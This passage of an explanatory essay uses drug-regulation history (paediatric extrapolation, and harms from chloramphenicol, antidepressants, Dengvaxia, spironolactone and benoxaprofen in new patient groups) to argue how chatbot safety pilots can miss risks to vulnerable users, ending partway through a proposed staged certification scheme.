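Enrolling adolescents in the same trials as adults raises ethical and practical problems. A placebo group that is acceptable for adults may not be for minors, the balance of risk and benefit has to meet a different standard, and the trial needs parental permission and clinics that can treat young people. If most participants are adults, joint trials also provide less evidence about adolescents than the headline results suggest.

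Results from adolescents can then help extend the evidence to younger children, if researchers check again that the two groups are similar. Drug companies already move down through age groups in this way. For juvenile idiopathic arthritis, they have used a study of drug levels and safety in children aged 6 to 17 to draw conclusions about those aged 2 to 6, according to Schneider (2023), in *Study*.

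### Belimumab, from adults to children

Belimumab treats lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. It blocks a protein that helps certain immune cells survive. The FDA approved it for adults in March 2011 and deferred the company's required study in 100 children aged 5 to 17.

Recruitment for the trial of belimumab in children was slow because childhood lupus is rare. The FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* of the drug records that the company got more time in 2014 and that the agency cut the target to 70 children in 2016. In the end, 93 took part. The trial lasted 52 weeks and compared belimumab with placebo, on top of standard treatment. *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus* reports that the investigators had judged a trial large enough for a formal statistical test unfeasible.

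E11A did not exist yet, but the FDA's reasoning followed much the same steps.

Adults and children with lupus have the same range of symptoms, but in children it affects the kidneys (about 30%) and the brain and nerves (about 25%) more often. Patients whose lupus began in childhood also had about three times the risk of death. These differences could have been a bigger problem than the FDA's conclusion suggests. The main adult trials had excluded people with severe kidney or brain disease, so there was no adult evidence from them for the forms of lupus that are a particular concern in children.

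Children and adults had similar drug levels after receiving the same dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The average concentration was 92 micrograms per millilitre in children aged 5 to 11, 112 in those aged 12 to 17, and 100 in adults. The average for the younger group came from only ten children, however, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 71 to 118.

The trial used the same measure of response to treatment as the adult trials, which required a clear fall in disease activity without worsening elsewhere. Of the children on belimumab, 52.8% met it, compared with 43.6% on placebo. Severe flares were also less common on the drug and took longer to occur (160 days against 82). But the confidence interval for the main result included both no effect and a harmful one, so the trial on its own did not show that belimumab worked in children.

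To fill this gap, FDA statisticians ran a Bayesian analysis that drew on results from the two main adult trials, and concluded that the treatment effect in children favoured belimumab. The FDA (2019) justified using the adult results on the grounds that the disease is sufficiently similar in adults and children. In April 2019 the agency approved belimumab for children aged 5 and over, making it the first lupus drug approved for children.

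The decision was probably right, because these children had few treatments and both the drug levels and the direction of the effect agreed with the adult data. Its weakness is that the FDA devised the Bayesian analysis after the trial had ended. The agency noted that the approach may be most useful when specified in advance, as E11A now recommends.

There was less evidence of safety than of benefit. The FDA found no new safety problems, but only 53 children had taken belimumab in the controlled part of the trial. A side effect that none of them had could still occur in about 1 in 18 children. The adult label already carried warnings about serious infections, depression and suicidality.

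Children waited eight years longer than adults for the infusion. They also waited for the version that patients can inject at home, which the FDA approved for adults in 2017. The company did not apply to extend that approval to children until July 2023, according to a second FDA *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation*.

### How well extrapolation has worked

The FDA has used extrapolation for most of the drugs that companies studied in children. Dunne and colleagues (2011), in *Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs*, reviewed 166 products with studies submitted between 1998 and 2008. The agency extrapolated efficacy from adults for 137 of them (82.5%), completely for 24 and partially for 113. Slides by Burckart of the FDA break the results down by the evidence required from children:

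| Evidence required from children | Products | Gained a new paediatric use or age group |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| Trial large enough to test efficacy, plus drug levels | 67 | 35 (52%) |
| Less demanding efficacy trial, plus drug levels | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Study of how response varies with exposure, or similar | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| Drug levels and safety | 10 | 9 (90%) |
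| Safety only | 14 | 6 (43%) |

Overall, 61% of products with extrapolation gained a new use or age group, compared with 34% of those without. The FDA used extrapolation where it already expected adults and children to respond alike. In the last two rows, nobody had to show that the drug worked in children, so it could not fail on that point. The difference therefore doesn't mean that extrapolation nearly doubles a drug's chance of working in children. The figures show that extrapolation gets more drugs approved for children, but they don't measure how often those approvals were correct.

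Later reviews disagree about how much the FDA extrapolates. *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023) covers 125 drugs with new paediatric labelling between 2015 and 2020, and finds complete extrapolation for 51%, up from 34% in 2009–2014. Schneider reports on an analysis of 265 products from almost the same years, in which 64 (24%) had full extrapolation and 105 (40%) had partial. The two teams evidently chose their samples and defined their categories differently, so the increase in the first review is more informative than the percentage from either one.

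Approaches change as evidence accumulates. Companies once had to run efficacy trials in children with polyarticular juvenile arthritis, which affects many joints. *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes how, after a workshop in 2019, the FDA decided that studies of drug levels could satisfy the legal requirement, with efficacy extrapolated from adults with rheumatoid arthritis. Cancer is an exception, and Schneider reports little use of extrapolation there.

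Trials that did test efficacy in children give a better idea of how well success in adults predicts success in children. *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* (Wharton et al., 2014) looked at 189 drugs whose makers had completed studies under the reward scheme between 1998 and 2012. Of the 186 drugs that had efficacy trials, 78 (42%) failed to show efficacy in children. Cancer, heart and hormone drugs failed more often than drugs for pain or the digestive system. The studies were still useful to doctors, because at least 62 of the 78 drugs got new information about children on their labels.

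A failed paediatric trial doesn't always mean that the drug doesn't work in children. FDA researchers studied 44 products with failed paediatric trials submitted between 2007 and 2014. According to a summary in Applied Clinical Trials, they attributed the failures to poor choice of dose, differences between the adult and childhood disease, and badly designed studies. Some companies had tested only one dose. Others had kept children to the exposure that worked in adults. This approach, exposure matching, assumes that the same exposure will work in children, so it can fail if the childhood disease needs more. Children can also respond strongly to placebo, which makes a real benefit harder to detect.

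Blood pressure drugs illustrate the problem of dose. *Pediatric antihypertensive trial failures* compares three trials that found higher doses worked better with three that did not. The successful trials used widely separated doses, formulations made for children, and diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) as their main outcome. The doses in the failed trials overlapped. Some of the drugs in the failed trials might well have worked in better ones. The children in the failed trials took on the risks of research and got little in return, an ethical concern that Contemporary Pediatrics raises about the failed programmes in general.

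Results have improved since. Burckart (2019) estimates that in 2012–2018, roughly 20–25% of drugs that had worked in adults failed when researchers tested them in children. The two figures may be based on slightly different ways of counting failures, but better dosing and trial design probably account for part of the fall.

### Late studies

Companies finish many of the pediatric studies required by the FDA years late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. The FDA had required studies in children for 179 of 552 drugs (32%). Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. More than half had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, the completion rate was about 60%, compared with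 an expected 92%.

Companies finished 71% of the studies that mainly measured drug levels or biological effects, but only 47% of those that mainly tested efficacy. This is a practical argument for extrapolation, since an unfinished efficacy study is less useful to children than a more modest study that the company completes.

Drug labels took longer to reflect unfavorable results from studies in children than favorable ones. The FDA added the new approval after 5.7 years on average when the studies supported use in children, while the label changed after 8.3 years when they failed to show that the drug was safe and effective in children. The exact gap is uncertain because only seven drugs are in the second group, but doctors could prescribe all seven off-label in the meantime.

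The FDA can publish a letter when a company misses a deadline for a pediatric study. When McGonigle and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the Pediatric Research Equity Act barred the agency from fining companies for these delays, although it could fine them for overdue studies in adults. Members of Congress had introduced bills in 2023 and 2024 to remove the exemption, but neither had passed.

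## Harms that appeared when medicines reached new groups

Regulators learn about many of a drug's harms only after it is on sale. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted a safety event whenever a drug left the market for safety reasons, the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent type on a label), or the agency issued a public safety notice. It found 123 events affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

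Events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs and about twice as frequent for biologics (drugs made from living cells), drugs with accelerated approval, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 560 drugs approved up to 2019 and found that a lower share, 23.2%, were affected. The new sample includes the earlier drugs, so it isn't an independent check. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drug safety. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of drugs approved before those powers took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance.

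The share also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* puts the share at 69% (36 of 52 drugs), mainly because it counts every new warning on the label. Only six of the 52 got a new boxed warning.

None of these figures is the share of drugs that harmed a new group. Downing and colleagues did not sort events by type of patient, and most events probably had nothing to do with patient type. MDedge, a medical news service, notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so many rare or slow harms first appear after approval, in the same kinds of patients the trials studied.

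In the five cases below, the harm did fall on a group that the earlier evidence had covered badly or not at all.

### Chloramphenicol in premature babies

Chloramphenicol is an antibiotic from the late 1940s that kills a wide range of bacteria. Its best-known danger in older patients was a blood disorder that killed very few of them. *Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982) gives estimates ranging from one death in 20,000 cases to one in 100,000. Doctors in the 1950s also gave the drug to premature babies, often to prevent infections.

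Some of these babies developed swollen bellies, vomited, turned cold and blue, and then went into circulatory collapse. Their skin became ashen, and doctors named the condition grey baby syndrome. The first case report came twelve years after the drug's discovery, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work.

Many premature babies died anyway, which makes the delay easier to understand. A doctor who lost one would not necessarily suspect the antibiotic, and an autopsy might not reveal a cause. Burns, Hodgman and Cass published the decisive comparison in 1959. They looked at premature babies whose mothers' waters had broken at least a day before birth, which raises the risk of infection. About 60% of the babies given only chloramphenicol died, as did 68% of those given it with penicillin and streptomycin. The death rate was 19% for babies given no antibiotics and 18% for those given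 only penicillin and streptomycin. Each group had only about 30 babies, but that was enough to show a difference this large.

An adult's liver attaches a sugar-like acid to chloramphenicol, which allows the kidneys to excrete it. Newborns have very little of the enzyme activity this requires, so each dose added to what remained of the last one. Much of this was already known. *Safe and effective chloramphenicol dosages for premature infants* cites a 1950 paper that identified the drug's breakdown products in urine and a 1958 paper on how poorly newborns carry out this step. But the 1958 paper was about jaundice, so doctors prescribing antibiotics had no particular reason to read it.

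Doctors later worked out lower doses for premature babies, so the remedy did not have to be a permanent ban.

### Antidepressants in children and young adults

Fluoxetine (Prozac) went on sale in the US in 1988. Concern about suicides among people taking it led the FDA to convene its outside advisers in 1991, and they found no clear evidence of an increased risk. Several later analyses of trials in adults also found no increase in suicides or attempts. Meanwhile, doctors prescribed fluoxetine and similar drugs to children, mostly off-label.

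In 2003, trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, suggested that it might be causing suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts in children and adolescents. The FDA asked manufacturers to search all their trials in these age groups. The agency's analysis covered 24 trials with more than 4,400 patients, according to The Hospitalist's *Safe use of SSRIs in young adults*. The risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was about 4% for patients on an antidepressant and 2% for those on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). None of the patients died by suicide. The FDA added a boxed warning in early 2005, about 17 years after fluoxetine went on sale.

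Companies had already run trials in the group that was harmed, but those trials had not revealed the harm. The trials averaged about 180 patients each, with half on placebo. If the drug doubled the risk, a typical trial would have four cases on the drug and two on placebo, a difference too small to notice. Companies had also recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour inconsistently, so the FDA had outside experts reclassify the reports before it pooled them.

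The agency then looked for the same effect in adults. In *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009) collected data from 372 trials with 99,231 participants. Companies searched their records for fragments such as "hang", "overdos-" and "gas", and discarded false matches such as "epigastric pain". Raters who did not know which treatment a person had received classified the remaining matches. The table gives the results for people with psychiatric disorders.

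| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drug | On placebo | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 (1.3%) | 21 of 2,621 (0.8%) | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) |
| 25–64 | 238 of 41,331 (0.6%) | 152 of 22,126 (0.7%) | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) |
| 65 and over | 12 of 3,907 (0.3%) | 24 of 2,397 (1.0%) | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) |
| All | 314 of 50,043 (0.6%) | 197 of 27,164 (0.7%) | 0.83 (0.69–1.00) |

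Overall, the drugs looked mildly protective. Only about a tenth of these participants were under 25, so the harm to them did not show in the average. Stone and colleagues note that the overall result depends on the participants' ages and would probably have been worse in a younger group.

The result for under-25s is uncertain on its own because its confidence interval just includes no effect. The trend across ages is stronger evidence. The odds ratio fell by 2.6% with each additional year of age, a decline that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

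Nobody knows why age matters. One old theory is that the drugs give depressed people the energy to act on suicidal thoughts before their mood improves. Stone and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have two separate effects, provoking suicidal thoughts in some patients and relieving the depression that causes such thoughts in others. Most of the trials left out the patients at highest risk of suicide and lasted only eight to ten weeks, so they cannot show what happens over years of treatment.

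#### The dispute over the warning

The warning itself may have done some harm. When the FDA extended it to young adults in 2007, the agency also added text about the benefits of treating depression and the suicide risk of leaving it untreated. The Hospitalist links this addition to concern about falling prescriptions and rising suicides among young people.

Lu and colleagues (2014) tested that concern in the *BMJ* with records from 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was about 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It also fell by about 15% among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a measure of suicide attempts, were about 22% above trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. Suicide deaths did not change. Soumerai and colleagues, a team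 that overlapped with Lu's, reviewed the better-designed studies in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care and been followed by more poisonings and suicides.

Barber, Azrael and Miller replied to Lu and colleagues in the same journal that poisoning with psychiatric drugs is a poor measure of suicide attempts because it misses most attempts, including overdoses of ordinary painkillers, and includes accidents. They added that other national data on self-harm in young people showed no such rise.

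The fall in treatment is fairly well established, but the rise in suicide attempts is much less certain because the estimate relies on a questionable measure and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Even if attempts did not rise, some of the adolescents who went without treatment would have benefited from it. A regulator or company that warns one group should therefore also check whether people inside or outside that group stop using something that was helping them.

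### Dengvaxia in children who had never had dengue

Four types of virus cause dengue, and a second infection with a different type is often worse than the first. DiazGranados, Langevin and colleagues (2021) report in *CYD Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine Performance by Baseline Immune Profile* that people who have had exactly one infection run the highest risk of severe disease. The likely reason is that antibodies against one type can help another type get into cells.

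Sanofi Pasteur tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, on tens of thousands of children in Asia and Latin America. In the two largest trials, the vaccine cut cases by 57% and 61%. But in 2015, longer follow-up showed more hospital admissions for dengue among vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 than among unvaccinated children of the same age. The company sought approval for people aged 9 and over, and the first country licensed the vaccine in December 2015. In April 2016, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for places where dengue was common. The Philippines started vaccinating schoolchildren that month and reached more than 800,000. The advisers revisited their recommendation in WHO's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018).

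Age was mostly a stand-in for previous infection, since a four-year-old is less likely than a twelve-year-old to have had dengue. In a child who has never had it, the vaccine probably acts like a symptomless first infection, so the first real infection can be as severe as a second. Fred Hutch's *Serotype is serious business for Dengue infection* (2018) notes that the pattern in the trials resembled that of natural second infections.

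Researchers could not check this directly, because they had taken blood from only a minority of the children before vaccination. By the time they suspected the problem, most vaccinated children had dengue antibodies whether or not they had ever been infected. To distinguish infection from vaccination, Sridhar, Luedtke and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, used a new test for antibodies to a dengue protein that the vaccine does not contain. They tested stored blood from month 13 of the trials to estimate which children had been infected before the trials began. The table shows the share of children who went to hospital with dengue within five years.

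| Children | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Never infected, aged 2–16 | 3.06% | 1.87% |
| Never infected, aged 9–16 | 1.57% | 1.09% |
| Infected before, aged 2–16 | 0.75% | 2.47% |
| Infected before, aged 9–16 | 0.38% | 1.88% |

The evidence of harm is weaker for the older children, the group eligible for the vaccine. Their hazard ratio was 1.41 (confidence interval 0.74 to 2.68). This was still in the same direction as the result for all ages (1.75, 1.14 to 2.70), and there was a plausible mechanism. On 29 November 2017, Sanofi announced that it no longer recommended the vaccine for people who had never had dengue (statement reproduced in slides by Wilder-Smith, 2018). The Philippines suspended its programme within days. The WHO also changed its advice, limiting the vaccine to people thought to have had dengue.

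Ordinary monitoring of the whole programme would probably not have detected the harm. Suppose a district vaccinates 1,000 children aged 9 to 16, 800 of whom have already had dengue. On the figures above, the vaccine prevents about 12 hospital admissions among those 800 and causes about one among the other 200, so total admissions fall sharply. The vaccine would reduce total admissions at these ages wherever more than about a quarter of children had already been infected. A stopping rule based on total admissions would never have halted the programme, even though vaccination left some children worse off.

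When a stage went badly, Sanofi in effect responded by leaving out the youngest children. But it should have sorted the children by previous infection instead of age. That would have required a blood sample from every child at the start, which is cheap compared with the rest of a vaccine trial. Researchers working on newer dengue vaccines have taken more care over this. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 49.6% of the 16,235 participants in the trial of Butantan-DV, a Brazilian vaccine, had evidence of earlier immunity.

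### Spironolactone in older heart patients

Spironolactone is an old, cheap diuretic that also blocks aldosterone, a hormone that damages a failing heart. The drug makes the body retain potassium, as do ACE inhibitors, which most patients with heart failure already take. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can stop the heart.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reported that 35% of patients on the drug died, compared with 46% on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was clear. Only 14 patients on the drug and 10 on placebo had serious hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium).

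Patients in the spironolactone trial were 65 years old on average. Two Belgian geriatricians, Dominique Vanpee and Christian Swine, wrote to the journal that the average age in their practice was 83. They warned that older people often have poor kidney function even when a standard blood test looks normal, and could develop hyperkalaemia after a single dose. Pitt replied that only four of the 24 patients with hyperkalaemia were 80 or older, according to *Some question study results on spironolactone treatment for CHF* (2000). This was not very reassuring without knowing how many trial patients were that old. Pitt also told doctors to monitor potassium and not to give the drug to patients with poor kidney function.

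Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, examined what happened next in Ontario. They linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, the rates changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
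|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The prescription rate jumped right after RALES was published. In a paper published five years after RALES, Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 alone there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia than expected and 73 more deaths in hospital, although the number of extra deaths could be anywhere from 27 to 120. They found no significant fall in total deaths or in readmissions for heart failure, so the benefit seen in the trial was not visible in Ontario.

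Age is only part of the explanation. RALES excluded people with high potassium or badly impaired kidneys. Its doctors tested patients' blood after one week, then every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, and regularly after that. Many patients in ordinary practice probably received neither the screening nor the tests.

Results were much better in Tayside, a region of Scotland. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, found that use of spironolactone among comparable heart patients there rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. The number of potassium tests among everyone taking the drug about doubled. Severe hyperkalaemia among the heart patients fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100, while mild cases became more common among people on the drug, which suggests that doctors were catching the problem early. Hospital admissions for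 hyperkalaemia stayed at a few a year.

Tayside has only about 400,000 people, and Wei and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between patients. Even so, at Ontario's rate the region would have had perhaps 25 to 30 extra admissions in 2001, but it had two in the last quarter of the year. The comparison is fairly good evidence that older patients could take the drug safely when doctors kept up the testing. The harm in Ontario probably came from giving the drug to frailer people while dropping the trial's precautions.

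### Benoxaprofen in the elderly

Eli Lilly sold benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, in Britain from 1980 under the name Opren. It stayed in the body longer than rival drugs, so patients needed only one dose a day. This was convenient for older people with stiff hands and was the drug's main selling point.

The figure behind that claim came from an early study of 17 healthy men aged 21 to 55, who took the drug for up to 11 days. According to *The Avoidable Scandal*, an essay on the case, half of a dose left their bodies in 30 to 35 hours. The researchers recommended starting further trials at 200 mg a day, but Lilly marketed the same 600 mg dose for everyone. About 500,000 people in Britain took the drug within two years.

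Elderly patients eliminated benoxaprofen much more slowly than younger patients, so the standard dose could build up in their bodies over weeks. At a conference in Paris in June 1981, researchers presented two studies of how the drug moves through the body. *The Avoidable Scandal* argues that regulators could have foreseen the danger from these studies and set a lower dose for older patients.

Individual doctors reported the harm. Hugh Taggart and Joan Alderdice of Belfast City Hospital described five women aged 80 to 86 who had taken benoxaprofen for three to seven months, developed jaundice and died. Taggart sent the findings to Lilly and the British regulator in March 1982 and published them in May. In June the regulator advised lower doses for the elderly. Britain suspended sales on 4 August, after 61 reported deaths, and Lilly withdrew the drug the same day. The US had approved it only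 that April. *The Avoidable Scandal* cites research by John Abraham, who argues that at the time of the US approval a Lilly executive knew of 29 deaths the company had not reported to the FDA.

Trials of benoxaprofen had included more than 2,000 patients with arthritis by 1980. Lilly at first said that no patients in its US trials had developed jaundice, then admitted to five non-fatal cases. Monitoring after the drug went on sale was not much better at revealing harm. Teeling Smith, who worked at a research body founded by the drug industry, estimates about one death per 10,000 patients, if the drug caused all the reported deaths. A British monitoring scheme that asked doctors about thousands of patients found three cases of liver damage possibly linked to the drug, but about two would have occurred anyway. Doctors could learn even less from the patients in a single practice. Newrick and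 Bainton (1987), in *Benoxaprofen‐adverse reactions and monitoring in general practice*, looked at 172 users and found no serious reactions.

It is less clear whether Britain should have banned the drug altogether. Teeling Smith mentions two patients who wrote to *The Times* that the relief was worth the risk and that they should be free to take the drug. Younger patients might have kept a useful medicine if Lilly had tested the dose in elderly patients before selling them the drug.

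### How large a separate stage would have had to be

A separate trial in the new group would have caught some of these harms quickly, but others only with thousands of participants. The trial sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates are those researchers eventually found, which nobody planning the trial would have known.

| Group | Difference to detect | People needed in each arm |
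|---|---|---|
| Premature babies on chloramphenicol | Deaths: 60% v. 19% | About 20 |
| Older heart patients on spironolactone, with ordinary care | Admissions for hyperkalaemia: perhaps 8% v. under 1% | About 100 |
| Children on antidepressants | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour: 4% v. 2% | About 1,100 |
| Children aged 2–16 who had never had dengue | Admissions over five years: 3.06% v. 1.87% | About 2,700 |
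| Adults under 25 on antidepressants | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour: 1.3% v. 0.8% | About 5,700 |

The spironolactone figure is the roughest. It assumes that the extra prescriptions in Ontario caused all the extra admissions, about one for every 13 additional users. The trial would also have needed to copy ordinary care. If its doctors had tested everyone's blood as often as the RALES doctors did, they would have prevented most of the harm, and Ontario's doctors would not have learned of the risk.

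Benoxaprofen is missing from the table because deaths were so rare. At a rate of one death per 10,000 patients, researchers would have to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The risk was higher among the very old, so a trial in that group could have been smaller, but it would still have had to be far larger than the usual early study and last for months.

A few blood samples from perhaps a dozen elderly volunteers could have shown, before anyone's liver failed, that benoxaprofen was accumulating, so counting deaths would have been the wrong approach. Blood samples could also have shown that chloramphenicol was accumulating in premature babies. A small separate stage can therefore be very useful if researchers have some idea of how a drug might cause harm and measure an early step in that process.

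No such shortcut existed for antidepressants because nobody knew the mechanism. Companies would have had to either run much larger trials in young people or agree in advance to record suicidal thoughts the same way and pool the results. The second option would have been much cheaper, and the FDA had to do it retrospectively anyway.

For Dengvaxia, 2,700 children in each arm is not many for a vaccine trial, but they had to be children who had never had dengue. Sanofi could not identify them without the missing blood samples from the start of the trial. Enrolling ten times as many children without taking those samples would only have strengthened the evidence that the vaccine worked well on average.

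### How often expansion goes well

These five cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often a drug harms a new group. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of every time doctors extended a drug to new patients, including the times nothing happened, and there doesn't seem to be one. The nearest thing is the set of paediatric trials under the US reward scheme, in which 42% of drugs failed to show efficacy in children, but that measures missing benefit rather than harm.

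The same bias affects the warnings that preceded some of these cases. Vanpee and Swine look prescient because of what happened in Ontario. Doctors write many such letters to journals, and people forget most of the ones that turn out to be wrong. Two or three good predictions don't show that experts can usually tell in advance which group a drug will harm.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some harms are never detected. Burns, Hodgman and Cass needed a comparison group to notice that an antibiotic was killing babies who were already likely to die, and Juurlink and colleagues needed the linked records of more than a million people to connect older heart patients' deaths from hyperkalaemia to the drug. In places without such records, similar numbers of these patients may well have died without anyone making that connection.

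## Why a good safety record with one group may not carry over

The share of users that a system harms depends partly on who is using it. If w is a group's share of all users and r is the risk to each member of that group, the overall risk R is the sum over all the groups:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

In a pilot without vulnerable users, w for that group is zero, so their risk does not affect the sum, however high it is. Even a perfect safety record in the pilot would provide no evidence about their risk.

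A pilot with only a few vulnerable users isn't much better than one with none. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1% of vulnerable users and nobody else. If vulnerable users make up 1% of the pilot, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If they make up 10% of the general public, it rises to 1 in 1,000 after release, even though neither the chatbot nor anyone's individual risk has changed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) advises drug safety staff to ask for an analysis by subgroup, because an average can hide differences between groups.

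### What zero cases can rule out

Serious harms are usually rare enough that a small pilot finds none. In that case, the rule of three, a rule of thumb from drug trials, gives an upper limit on the risk. If each of n users has a probability p of coming to harm, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the risk were any higher, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one case. The approximation works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations.

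Suppose 20,000 people try a chatbot in a pilot and none of them comes to serious harm. The upper limit on the overall risk is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. But if only 200 of them were vulnerable, the limit for that group is 3/200, or 1.5%. Among a million vulnerable users, a risk of 1.5% would mean 15,000 cases. The two limits are consistent because each corresponds to about three expected cases in the pilot, and all three could be among the 200 vulnerable people.

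At this level of confidence, 15,000 is the upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They advise starting from whatever else is known about the risk. A company with good evidence from an earlier model could reasonably assume a risk well below 1.5%, but it would be relying mainly on that evidence, since 200 users without a problem add little.

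Lowering the limit for vulnerable users to 0.015% would take 20,000 of them. If they make up 1% of the people who sign up, the pilot would need two million users. Recruiting vulnerable users on purpose would take far fewer people.

All of this assumes that the company would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a finding of no harm. If the company's monitoring catches only one case in ten, the limit for the 200 vulnerable users rises from 1.5% to 15%.

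### Users who read a reply differently

The statistics show only that the risk to vulnerable users could be higher. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives a reason to expect a higher risk for some psychiatric patients.

A language model generates text using probabilities learned from a huge amount of writing, so its typical reply suits the way most people use and understand language. Some psychiatric patients interpret language differently. Most readers would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a polite request, but someone with paranoia might take it as an instruction to kill themselves.

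The model can also misjudge what the user means. In the main example, a person with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia writes that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. A typical reply would suggest contacting the police or going into hiding. That is sensible advice for someone in real danger, but it reinforces the patient's delusion. The patient may well like the answer, so user ratings might not reveal the problem.

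Making the model more truthful would not be enough. A single message does not contain enough information to determine whether the cartel exists. Even a psychiatrist who knows that a belief is false has to decide whether to acknowledge the patient's feelings, gently challenge the belief or change the subject. The right choice depends on the patient's state and trust in the psychiatrist.

Garcia and colleagues also doubt that better prompts would solve the problem, because there is no systematic method for writing them and patients who are in distress or have an intellectual disability may find writing them especially hard. These are good reasons not to rely on patients' prompts, but weaker objections to system prompts, which the app's operator writes once for everyone. Anthropic said that a system prompt had largely fixed Fable 5's problems with conversations about suicide and self-harm.

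Another option is fine-tuning, or training the model further on selected examples, such as transcripts of therapy with patients who have a particular diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues accept that this could help with well-studied conditions. But patients with the same diagnosis differ a lot, and their paper cites a count of 227 possible combinations of symptoms in major depression alone. Some patients also don't recognise their own symptoms, so their carers may not know about them either.

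Whether a response is safe also depends on the user's circumstances. The paper describes a hypothetical patient who becomes paranoid when their routine breaks down. Snow has closed the only nearby shop, their medication is running low, and the partner who usually calms them is stuck at work. A fine-tuned model might suggest calling the partner, which could make the patient feel more alone. Tracking the patient's location and phone use might provide the missing details, but it would invade their privacy and could worsen the paranoia.

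The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment, and the reply about the cartel is hypothetical. One reply can sometimes suit both kinds of user. For example, developers can train a model to ask what happened and whether the person is safe right now, which would be reasonable whether or not there is a cartel. Human therapists misread patients too, so a chatbot isn't unacceptable just because nobody can eliminate the problem. Testing is needed to find out how often chatbots misread users and how much harm results.

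### Dynamic Contextual Certification

Garcia and colleagues conclude that anyone deploying a chatbot in psychiatry must manage the risk through how they introduce it. They propose Dynamic Contextual Certification, which approves a chatbot for a specific use in a specific context.

This idea comes from *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to machines such as delivery drones. In the paper's example, a drone has to land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. Buildings block the signal more often in a city than in a suburb, so the same drone is more likely to land on a delivery robot in the city. Approval for the suburb should therefore not cover the city.

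For chatbots, the process has four phases:

1. In the pilot, patients use the chatbot in a low-risk setting under close clinical supervision. It might support therapy for mild depression or anxiety, for example. Researchers log the conversations to find out where the chatbot works and where patients' interpretations start to conflict with the aims of therapy.
2. In targeted expansion, the chatbot moves to an adjacent group, for example from patients with chronic depression to patients who have both depression and anxiety. Trained staff watch for problems. Good results in mild anxiety don't justify using it for acute panic disorder or psychosis without specific tests.
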